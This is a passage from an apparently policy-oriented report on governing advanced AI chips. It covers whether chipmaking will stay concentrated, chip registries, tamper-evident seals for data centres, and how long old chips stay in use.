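Foreign buyers would probably be nearly as wary of a dormant control as of an active one. Ansari also warns that laws requiring mechanisms that nobody has built yet would be unenforceable and would damage regulators' credibility. A law could avoid that by first requiring features that already exist, such as signed firmware, while the government funded research on the mechanisms that don't.

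### Whether chipmaking will stay concentrated

Ansari sees a second deadline because governments can require controls on nearly all advanced chips only while a few companies in a few countries make them. Ansari thinks this opportunity could close by about 2032 in a pessimistic scenario or 2036 in an optimistic one. If work began in January 2027, the 2024 estimate would put completion after the pessimistic date but about a year or more before the optimistic one. The dates are rough scenarios, so the comparison is not very reliable, but it explains why Ansari wants the research to start soon.

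Evidence on whether chipmaking is spreading is mixed. Ansari cites one author who describes China as generations behind in key parts of chipmaking, and another who finds some Chinese chips close to recent Western designs. Ansari also cites a game-theory model in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up a rival's own innovation. Governments that impose such controls might therefore lose their advantage sooner.

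Chip production could also stay concentrated well beyond 2036. In November 2026, Epoch AI still found the same bottlenecks at TSMC, ASML and the memory makers, and Huawei's separate supply chain had accounted for only about 6% of AI chips in 2025. TSMC is building factories in Arizona, Japan and Germany, which spreads production across countries but doesn't give chip designers an alternative to TSMC.

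Ansari's other reasons for urgency are better algorithms and training across distant sites, neither of which requires a new chip factory. Even if TSMC kept its position for another 20 years, controls on its new chips would not stop developers from training dangerous models on old ones if a modest number were enough. Magic's very cheap training run suggests that this is a more immediate threat to the plans than Chinese chipmaking.

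### What to do about the old chips

Authorities could start by registering the chips that already exist. Ansari rates chip registries as near-term and recommends that countries start agreeing on common standards now. Recent sales records would cover most of the computing power, because at 2.5-fold annual growth the last two years of sales account for 84% of it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* likewise states that the last two years would make up a large majority even if chips lasted forever. The older 16%, about 6 million H100-equivalents in January 2027, would be harder to trace.

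Inspectors could then fit existing machines with seals, locks and cameras that reveal tampering. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting known methods to AI data centres would take two to ten person-years, and that a solution would be ready to deploy in one to three years. They propose having outside experts try to defeat it, because some seals used under nuclear treaties have reportedly been compromised. Repairs are a particular problem because a technician who opens a machine to fix it could also tamper with it.

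Old chips would take a long time to wear out. At the 0.45% annual failure rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, 96% would still work after ten years, though failures would presumably become more common with age. Frontier developers switch to newer chips for training much sooner. For leading chips since Nvidia's V100, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. The chips then stay in wide use for other work.

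Owners will probably retire more chips because of electricity costs than because of breakdowns. Leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so a chip released four years later does almost four times as much work with the same power. A data centre that is short of electricity therefore has a good reason to replace its old chips, but it may sell them, and a buyer who wants to avoid oversight would accept the higher power bill. A registry would need to track each chip until it is destroyed, as Belfield proposes, and governments might have to pay owners to scrap chips that still work.
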